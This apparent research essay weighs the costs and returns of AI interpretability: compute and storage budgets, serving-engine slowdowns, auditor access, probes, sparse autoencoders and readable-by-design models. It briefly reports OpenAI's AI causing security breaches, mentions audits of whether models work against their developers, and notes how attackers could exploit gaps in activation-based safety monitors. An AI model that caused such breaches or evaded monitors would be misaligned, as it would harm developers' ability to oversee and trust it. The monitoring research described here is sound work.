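Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In December 2026, its interpretability team still described its newest tools as too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. But Amodei also hoped for partial gains, and the monitors that Anthropic and Google have deployed are gains of that kind.

### Doubts about the return

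Hendrycks and Hiscott reach the opposite conclusion about *mechanistic* interpretability, the attempt to explain models through their neurons and circuits. They regard a large model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a short explanation could cover everything such a model does. A short explanation would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

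They add that the field has had more than a decade to produce results. After reviewing feature visualisation, saliency maps, studies of single neurons in BERT, an interpretability study of the Chinchilla model, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they judge the returns "roughly nonexistent". They recommend cutting resources for mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail. They attribute much of its popularity to the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers.

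That judgement was too sweeping even in 2025 if it covers everything called interpretability, since partial methods had already exposed faults in datasets and models. But the essay favours one way of studying a model's internals, *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. The essay writers' colleagues helped develop it. The probes Google has deployed in Gemini work in a broadly similar way. Their success is evidence against abandoning interpretability as a whole, but it also fits the essay's claim that developers can make models safer without tracing circuits.

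A poor record does not show what additional funding would achieve either. Early research may have been unproductive because the methods were bad, in which case better methods could improve the return, or because the problem is too hard for more money to have much effect. The failures listed in the essay are consistent with both explanations.

Barez and colleagues are more sympathetic to the field but warn about its opportunity costs. Money for interpretability could instead pay for safety training, monitoring of outputs or better controls on what agents can do. Suppose an additional sum spent on monitoring outputs would prevent eight serious incidents, and the same sum spent on interpretability would prevent three. Moving that money from monitoring to interpretability would make the public less safe, even if both were worth more to society than they cost.

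Companies capture only part of the benefit of other safety work too, so the argument about benefits to outsiders supports more spending on safety in general. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who uses the gap with scaling to argue for interpretability in particular. To justify a larger share for interpretability, its supporters need evidence that it does something the alternatives cannot, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's outputs hide. Barez and colleagues think the need for mechanistic analysis may shrink as training improves, although they expect researchers to need it in the near term.

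They recommend spreading investment across several approaches and estimating how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money. They also oppose making companies wait for complete understanding before every release, because this would delay useful applications and the lessons that come from real use. The estimate is a sensible request, but it is hard to make while the field lacks accepted measures of success.

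### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

A commercial reason to spend more on interpretability emerged in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. That summer, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with the startup, Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

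The timing fits the economic account. A company gains little from preventing failures that mainly harm other people. Breaches inside OpenAI gave it a direct reason to pay for explanations, as if the 6 in the example had risen above 10. Still, a possible acquisition is imperfect evidence of demand for interpretability, because a buyer may also want to hire scarce researchers or keep them from a rival.

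The sale did not happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another role. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would study its models and safeguards from within the company. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all evaluate AI systems. Depending on what each assessment needs, assessors can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

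Goodfire has a different job from the other assessors. Apollo, for example, will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and its main audience as OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

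NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme as a whole falls far short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Even if the programme is weak as independent oversight, Goodfire's part in it shows that OpenAI sees a use for interpretability during model training.

### Is the demand for understanding or for debugging?

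Goodfire describes a market mainly for debugging. It says customers want to "reliably design, edit, and debug models" before trusting them with important work. Its platform helps them examine training data, correct a model's behaviour and monitor it in use. The company reports that using interpretability during training halved the rate at which a language model made things up.

Another project shows how debugging can begin before training. Ai2 is a non-profit institute that releases its models with their training data. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire studied Ai2's *preference training*, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. This is good evidence that the tools can be useful,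 but weaker evidence of what customers will pay for, because Goodfire used openly available materials.

A customer who wants a fault in a model corrected can test the fix without judging the explanation behind it. If the model makes up half as many facts as before and otherwise performs as well, the fix has worked, even if the engineers were wrong about why. This makes debugging easier to sell than understanding, and it means that commercial success would not show that Goodfire's explanations are faithful.

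Biology is the clearest exception. Prima Mente, a company that trains models on biological data, worked with Goodfire to find out what one of its models had learned. Goodfire says the work identified a new class of biomarkers, measurable signs that could help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire is also working with Mayo Clinic, a hospital and research group, to reverse-engineer models trained on genomes. The product in these projects is an understanding of what the model has learned. But the customers want to learn about disease, and they can check a proposed biomarker against patients' data without fully understanding the network that suggested it.

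Commercial funders are therefore likely to favour work on monitors, faulty training data and scientific models over a complete account of how a general-purpose chatbot works. This work may still advance the broader research, since tracing a fault can require new methods and reveal unexpected structure. Whether outsiders benefit will depend partly on how much companies publish, and OpenAI's researchers will be the first to see what Goodfire finds there.

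## What does it take to run these methods on a large deployed model?

Goodfire's work inside OpenAI and Google's probes in Gemini depend on numbers that a deployed model normally overwrites within milliseconds. Engineers have to copy those numbers out, sometimes store them, train tools on them, and run the tools without slowing the service much. People or AI agents then have to interpret the results.

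### Collecting and storing activations

Researchers usually collect activations with a *hook*, a small function attached to one part of the model. The hook runs whenever that part produces an output, and can copy or change it. Libraries such as NNsight and TransformerLens make hooks easy to write.

The copies are large. Take a model with 80 layers, a residual stream of width 8,192 and two bytes per number, which is typical of a model with about 70 billion parameters:

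80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.31 megabytes per token

A billion tokens therefore produce 1.31 petabytes of activations. The text takes up about four bytes per token, so the activations take up more than 300,000 times as much space.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to train a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They collected activations at three points in each layer, stored each number in four bytes, and trained most SAEs on 4 or 8 billion tokens. With 8 billion tokens, the same method would produce about 63 petabytes for the 80-layer model. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2, which covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, required about 110 petabytes.

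A team can store a model's activations or run the model again whenever it needs them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage therefore makes sense for a team training many SAEs on the same data. A team training only one can use each activation as the model produces it and then discard it.

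Many projects need far less storage. One layer of the 80-layer model produces 16 kilobytes per token, so storing one vector for each of a probe's 10,000 labelled examples would take 164 megabytes.

### Training dictionaries and transcoders

To train an SAE, a team has to run the original model and then fit the dictionary to its activations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the total as

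arithmetic operations = 2ND + 6PD

where N is the number of parameters in the model, P the number in the dictionaries, and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 380 million tokens, SAEs with about 8,000 items in every layer take 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Running the model accounts for about 60% of that. With 32,000 items per layer, the total rises to 2.1 × 10¹⁹ and the model's share falls below 30%.

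By the same formula, training an SAE with 131,072 items on every layer of the 80-layer model would take 9.4 × 10²¹ operations for 8 billion tokens. That is about 6,500 hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, running at 40% of its peak speed. This is beyond many university groups, but it is only about 0.15% of the computing needed to train an 80-layer model like this one on 15 trillion tokens.

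Experimentation adds to the compute required. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, partly because the team released over 2,000 SAEs with different sizes and levels of sparsity. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training five transcoders on all layers of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 140 hours on an H200, a newer chip than the H100, while runs and tuning on a single layer of that model took about 300 hours. Small studies can still require modest compute. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) estimates that its experiments took about 180 H100-hours, based on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

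Cross-layer transcoders scale worse because their features contribute to later layers as well as their own, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained them only for models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. With efficient code, computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the team still had to split the parameters across many chips.

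*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 H100-hours. The transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, far more than the model it explains. The same design for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would have about 390 billion parameters. If training time rose in proportion to parameters, it would take about 2,700 H100-hours to train on the same amount of text. This estimate could be several times too high. Between GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the transcoder's parameters increased 12-fold but the training time only 3.5-fold, although the GPT-2 run used slower, higher-precision arithmetic.

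### Why serving software resists inspection

Companies serve models with software designed for speed, such as the open-source engine vLLM. Much of that speed comes from optimizations that hide or discard activations.

One shortcut merges several operations so that the chip never writes the intermediate results to its main memory. FlashAttention, a standard way of computing attention, works through a prompt in blocks and discards the attention weights as it goes. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies it to keep only the weights above a chosen threshold. The weights for one token add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.1 each head keeps at most ten per token, however long the prompt is. A weight's provisional value can only fall as the program reads more blocks, so it can safely discard any value already below the threshold. Keeping these weights raised the time per generated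 token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for calculating the weights a second time.

Serving engines also record a sequence of chip operations, called a *CUDA graph*, and replay it without involving the computer's main processor. An ordinary hook runs on the main processor, so the engine has to stop replaying and launch every operation separately. This can slow the model far more than the hook's own calculation does.

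The engine processes tokens from many users together, and the mix changes at every step, so a tool has to track which activations belong to which user or it could steer the wrong person's reply. Activations can also change slightly with the other requests in the batch, because the chip may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. As a result, a probe might flag a borderline conversation on one run and pass it on the next. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which describes a live activation monitor, notes that vLLM has a mode that removes this variation for Qwen3-4B but not for Gemma-3-4B.

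At reduced precision, even reading a value can change the model's output. A common two-byte format can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between, so it stores 1.003 as 1. The chip may keep more digits inside a merged operation, but it loses them if a hook forces it to write the value out. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that reading attention queries and keys altered a small Qwen model's output in this way. Reading values at most other hook positions left the output identical to the last bit.

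Large models also run on several chips, with different layers or slices of a layer on each. A tool then has to collect the pieces and label them so another program can reassemble them. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier interpretability methods could not work with this arrangement on models above 10 billion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to collect activations from individual experts, because each one receives only some of the tokens. If every token goes to 8 of 128 experts, the average expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens, so collecting its activations on a billion tokens takes 16 billion tokens of text. Every token passes through the residual stream, so a probe there avoids the problem.

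### Measured slowdowns

Several groups have built tools that work with these shortcuts instead of switching them off. Blum and colleagues' OrigaMI inserts interpretability methods into the recorded graph. Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib copies activations into a separate buffer on the chip and moves them out while the model keeps running.

| Tool | Task | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Steer one layer | 443% | Blum and colleagues |
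| NNsight | Steer one layer | 154% | Blum and colleagues |
| OrigaMI | Steer one layer | 1.2% | Blum and colleagues |
| NNsight | Copy seven values per layer | 62% on average | Yu and colleagues |
| PyTorch hooks | Copy seven values per layer | 47% on average | Yu and colleagues |
| DMI-Lib | Copy seven values per layer | 3.6% on average | Yu and colleagues |

The two figures for NNsight are not comparable because Blum and colleagues measured it against vLLM, while Yu and colleagues used slower software as their baseline. Each team also tested its own tool against competing tools. Still, steering one layer only adds a vector to the residual stream, so a slowdown of more than 100% must come almost entirely from the software.

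vLLM now has its own way to extract activations, which its developers added for another purpose. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, and the guesses improve if the small model receives the large model's activations. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how the new feature reuses that pathway. It saves activations only for the prompt, so someone studying a reply has to submit the finished reply as part of a new prompt. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, published by DMI-Lib's developers, reports that the feature cuts prompt-processing speed by 20–42%.

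Another tool, *vLLM-Lens*, comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It runs about 20% slower than plain vLLM when copying one layer's activations, and it works on models split across many machines. On 16 H100s, it took under four and a half minutes to test three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. Size alone therefore no longer prevents researchers from probing the largest open models.

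Copying all activations off the chip is still impractical. At 10,000 tokens a second, the 80-layer model would produce 13 gigabytes of residual-stream activations per second. When Yu and colleagues recorded all 325 available values while a model read prompts, the link between the chip and main memory could not keep up, and the slowdown exceeded 570%. Their tool can then slow the service or leave some requests out of the record. Gaps may be acceptable in a research dataset, but an attacker could exploit them in a safety monitor by sending requests at busy times. A probe mostly avoids this problem because the chip can calculate the probe's score and send out only that number.

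### Running costs, from probes to written descriptions

The 80-layer model performs about 70 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each parameter. The table compares this with the extra work each method needs.

| Method | Extra multiplications | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00001% |
| Logit lens on one layer, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |
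| SAE with 131,072 items on one layer | 1.07 billion | 1.5% |
| SAEs of that size on all 80 layers | 86 billion | 120% |
| A 200-token description of one activation, written by a copy of the model | 14 trillion | 200 times |

The SAE rows include only the encoder, which is enough to find the active items. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders belong in the last row because a second language model has to generate every word. At about 200 tokens per description, describing 50 tokens per transcript, as Anthropic did when auditing Claude Opus 4.6, would mean generating about 10,000 tokens. That is feasible for an audit or a flagged conversation, but it would take a lot of compute to do for every user's request. Integrated gradients and attribution graphs need backward passes, which serving engines do not normally perform, so researchers usually run these methods on a separate copy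 of the model.

The actual overhead can be higher than calculated. Blum and colleagues found that an SAE on one layer added 2.6–9.1% to the time per token, and SAEs on five layers added 13.5–42.8%. Part of the slowdown came from memory use. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four chips, leaving less room for the stored keys and values of users' conversations. As a result, the engine could handle about 35 requests at once instead of 50.

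OrigaMI can switch a method on or off in microseconds, whereas restarting the engine took 28 to 60 seconds. An operator could therefore run a probe that needs little compute on all traffic and turn on an SAE only when needed.

### Access for outsiders

These requirements matter only to people with access to the model's internals. Anyone with enough chips can study an open model such as Kimi K2.5, but developers of the leading closed models usually let outsiders see only the outputs.

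In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for prompts that cause failures, examine activations, and fine-tune the model to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. They conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, since finding no problems is weaker evidence of safety when access was limited.

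Auditing games provide mixed evidence on whether auditors need more than black-box access. The one team that failed to find the hidden objective lacked the weights and training data, but the best tool in *AuditBench* used only prompts. This does not refute the argument for access, because an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test. However, activations may add little until auditors have better ways to use them.

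Companies have security reasons to refuse access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune away its refusals. Activations reveal less, but a competitor could use large quantities of them to train an imitation. An attacker could use gradients to write prompts that evade the safeguards.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections that would let auditors work without taking a copy of the weights. An auditor could send code to the company's servers and receive only the results, or work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. NNsight already lets researchers run experiments on remote servers, but an auditor using such a system would have to trust that the server held the same model as the public service. OpenAI's embedded assessments are closer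 to on-site access than to remote access.

### Who does the work?

Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million dictionary items. At one minute each, naming them would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. McDougall and colleagues therefore used a language model instead of human raters, both to write explanations and to test them on new texts. Using a model also takes resources, and one evaluation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used 50,000 to 80,000 judgments by Claude.

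Engineers also have to maintain the software. Schmitt-Ulms notes that modified versions of vLLM need repeated repairs as its internals change, and someone has to choose OrigaMI's hook positions for each new architecture. *vLLM-Lens* reports that AI coding agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals but could add hooks to the finished tool fairly easily. Shared resources also reduce duplicated work. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists free cross-layer transcoders for two small models and a library for training more on limited hardware.

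Some systems now attempt the whole research process. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proposes a hypothesis, chooses among 32 interpretability methods, runs the experiment, checks the result and revises the work. People set the goals and the criteria for success. When reproducing 16 published papers, the system carried out experiments more reliably than Claude Code, a general coding agent. But reproducing a paper is easier than making a discovery, because someone has already chosen a question that has an answer.

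In one Mechanist investigation, the agents studied how a small model answers questions about people's false beliefs. For example, James might believe the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The agents found that switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the real location from 0.78 to 0.21, and raised accuracy on questions about James's belief to 1.00.

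Wang and colleagues interpret these as separate heads for separate kinds of belief. The second result also has a simpler explanation, because a model that always repeated the place named in the prompt would get every question about James's belief right and every question about the real location wrong. To tell these explanations apart, the agents could use prompts that mention Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes the final is there. If the model still answered "Los Angeles" with the three heads off, the heads probably stop it from copying the prompt, whether or not the prompt describes a belief.

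## Does it cost less to build interpretability in or to add it later?

Developers need hooks, dictionaries and labelling agents because they train a model first and try to explain it afterwards. They could instead train a model that people can interpret directly. This usually makes training more expensive or the model less capable, but it may save work on every later release.

### Rudin's case for readable models

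Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are interpretable by design. A post hoc explanation cannot match its model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while getting the reasons wrong. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in US arrest data, so an explanation based on race could closely imitate a model that never uses race.

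Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. One example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

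An algorithm found these rules by minimising

error rate + λ × number of rules

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain a mistake. COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it.

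Readable models can end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin argues that a limited dataset often allows many different models to perform almost equally well, and that at least one of them is probably simple enough for people to understand. Finding it can require specialist knowledge and a lot of computing, which Rudin considers worth paying for when mistakes are serious.

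### Why text and images are harder

The arrest rules work because age and prior offences already mean something to people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear models and decision trees assume such inputs. A single pixel means almost nothing to a person, and a list of pixel rules that could recognise a dog would be far too long to read. Nobody has found a short list of rules for producing conversation either.

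Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into the network. Her example is a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from, though harder to train. A user can see which patches the network treated as similar but may not know why, because the network learned its measure of similarity through ordinary training.

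### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts properties that people have named, then calculates its answer from those properties alone. A bird classifier might give "red breast" a score of 0.9 and "long beak" a score of 0.2. If the weights of these properties for "robin" are 3 and −1, the robin score is 3 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.5. A user who sees that the breast is brown can set the first score to 0, which lowers the robin score to −0.2.

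The design needs concept labels for its training data. Developers often generate them with another model, which may be unreliable. Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of an image and asked three vision-language models to compare them. All three often ranked the copies wrongly, and two models' answers depended on which image came first. The researchers fixed the ranking for one model without retraining it, by matching each image to the nearest in a series of examples already sorted by redness.

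The design also limits what information the model can use. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories with 623 concepts. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The pure bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size, because 623 concepts are not enough to determine the next word.

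Developers can add a *residual*, a channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out. This closed most of the gap, but the model relied less on the concepts when the residual was unrestricted. The concepts were still readable, but changing one had only about a third as much effect on the output as in the pure bottleneck.

The team's own design keeps the residual from affecting the part of the model that uses concepts. It had the lowest perplexity of the four readable designs, and its concepts had about twice as much effect as those in the model with an unrestricted residual. The researchers say in their summary that such models match ordinary ones, but in their results section they report only that residuals close most of the gap.

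### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this approach is a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a layer that splits the score of each possible output token into three parts:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which an automated system used to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts on its own. Guide Labs reports that known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. That figure is a poor measure of how much of an output people can interpret, because it includes concepts that have no names. For example, if known concepts contribute 3, unknown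 concepts 2 and the remainder 1, concepts account for 83% of the total, but named concepts account for only half.

In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs said the model can trace any token it generates to its training data. According to the technical report, however, the system retrieves training passages similar to the output, and the company does not claim that these passages caused the output.

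Guide Labs concludes that interpretability adds only a small, fixed penalty. Its Steerling model averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8. Those models also differ in data and architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to Steerling's concept layer alone.

Guide Labs ran a better comparison on smaller models, training them with and without the layer. The largest of those with the layer used about 1/250 of Steerling's training compute. In models with 10 million parameters, the layer made up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. Guide Labs acknowledges that this handicaps the smallest models with the layer and probably makes the design seem to improve faster with scale than it does. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models.

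About a third of the concepts in the concept layer never became active when the researchers tried to steer the model after its main training run. Further training with examples of steering raised the model's score on a steering test from 1.020 to 1.148 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 on the earlier version.

Barbiero and colleagues, who propose a rival design, ran an outside test of Steerling. They found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of its named concepts, which supports the claim that the model uses them, but they left the unknown concepts out of the calculation. They also found that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect, and that restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse. In their small models, changing concepts by Steerling's method had the weakest average effect of the four designs, but it worked well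 for suppressing or promoting words related to a chosen concept.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make a model's connections readable instead of adding named concepts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

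The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For the same accuracy, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

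Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a strong result because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as equally capable ordinary models. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that anyone will build leading models this way.

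An independent replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found problems with the method that extracts them. The method produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, which was to continue phrases like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. In another test, many of the extracted circuits chose a pronoun by reversing the gender of the wrong person, a rule the full model could not have been using. These findings count against the extraction method more than against sparse training, but they also show that a model designed to be readable can still be explained unfaithfully.

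### The bill for adding explanations later

A developer who starts with an ordinary model avoids these penalties but has other work to do, starting with building the interpretability tools. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every layer of a large model takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the model, as the estimates for an 80-layer model showed, but someone also has to label and check the features the SAEs find.

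When a model is updated, developers may need new labeled examples to retrain its probes. A harmful request is still harmful after the update, so they can reuse the examples for a probe that detects such requests. But a probe for lies needs new examples from the updated model, and these are hard to label reliably.

Even a tool that still works needs revalidation. If fine-tuning raises all of a probe's scores by the same amount, the probe's AUROC does not change, but a fixed threshold will flag more harmless requests. Engineers also have to keep the tool compatible with the serving software, which changes separately from the model.

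Some choices cannot be reversed without retraining. A developer can add a concept layer to a finished model, but according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees than building the layer in from the start. Building it in early can also limit later changes. Guide Labs fixed its concept library before training, so adding a concept that auditors later need would take extra work.

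As a compromise, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. The method worked less well on a second task, and the ordinary model had only four layers.

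### Do tools survive an update?

Adding interpretability later costs much less if tools built for one version of a model still work on the next. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

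The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Because a linear probe measures only one direction, a 30° rotation alone would leave 87% (cos 30°) of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, which is usually enough to rank them correctly. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on new types of prompt from the original collection, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

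The results are encouraging for one kind of probe. But the probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, so a developer who reuses one may repeat these errors. The study did not test successors made by reinforcement learning alone, because the available ones had barely changed from their base models.

Evidence on SAEs is more mixed:

| Study | Reused on | Result |
|---|---|---|
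| Kissane and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos | Chat version of Mistral-7B | Recovered 98.85% of the loss, against 99.01% for a new SAE |
| Kissane and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos | Chat version of Gemma 2B (first generation) | Poor reconstruction |
| Galichin and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos | Chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Reconstruction 7–8% worse, and features active in different patterns |
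| Lieberum and colleagues | Chat version of Gemma 2 9B | Almost as little damage to predictions as with new SAEs |

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs also transferred well to the chat version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, except at the deepest layer.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its labels are no longer right. If a feature labeled "deception" starts activating in a different pattern, it may need a new label. Safety training may also change the very thing an auditor wants to monitor. Tsatsos cites evidence that some training methods create a new mechanism for refusing requests.

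All these results are for models built from the same base model. In one experiment with models trained to misbehave on a trigger, a direction that detected the misbehaviour worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. Developers will therefore probably have to rebuild most of their tools for each new base model, but may need only checks and small repairs for each fine-tuned version.

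### When would a readable design pay for itself?

Suppose a readable design adds 20 units to the cost of a training run, and explaining an ordinary model costs 5 for each released version. The two approaches cost the same at four versions, and the readable design costs less from the fifth. This assumes that all the versions are fine-tuned from one base model and that fine-tuning leaves the readable parts intact. If every version needs a new training run, the readable design always costs more, because it adds 20 per version instead of 5.

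Faithfulness and capability can be included in the calculation:

break-even number of versions = B / (r + f − k)

B is the extra cost of training a readable model, and r is the cost of retrofitting one version. For each version, f is the loss from faults that a less faithful retrofit misses, and k is the value lost because the readable model is less capable. If k is at least r + f, the readable design never recovers B.

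| Situation | Readable design, n versions | Retrofit, n versions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 5n | 4 |
| Retrofit misses faults costing 3 per version | 20 | 8n | 2.5 |
| Readable model loses 4 per version | 20 + 4n | 5n | 20 |
| Both of these | 20 + 4n | 8n | 5 |
| Readable model loses 6 per version | 20 + 6n | 5n | Never |
| Tools transfer, so later versions cost 1 each | 20 | 5 + (n − 1) | 16 |

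The value of f is especially uncertain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* confirms, in a small artificial model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can match the model's behaviour while collapsing a chain of steps, as they seemed to do in the Copenhagen example. This error does no harm if a developer only wants ideas to test, but it could be expensive if the developer relies on the explanation to approve a release.

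The published figures allow only rough estimates of the rest. Steerling's concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters, so it may add about 4% to the training compute. SAEs for every layer of the 80-layer model would take about 0.15%. One concept layer would therefore use about as much compute as 27 sets of SAEs. This comparison mixes two models and leaves out labelling and staff time, which could easily be the larger costs.

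The estimate is much less favourable to building interpretability in when the model is weight-sparse. If an ordinary training run costs 100 units, training an equally capable sparse model costs at least 10,000. The difference would pay for 1,980 retrofits at 5 units each, and it doesn't include the extra cost of answering users.

### Reasons to wait

A company that commits to a readable design today may regret it if post hoc methods improve. If the cost of retrofitting fell from 5 to 2 per version, the company in the original example would break even after ten versions instead of four. It would also be committed to whichever concepts and training method looked best at the start.

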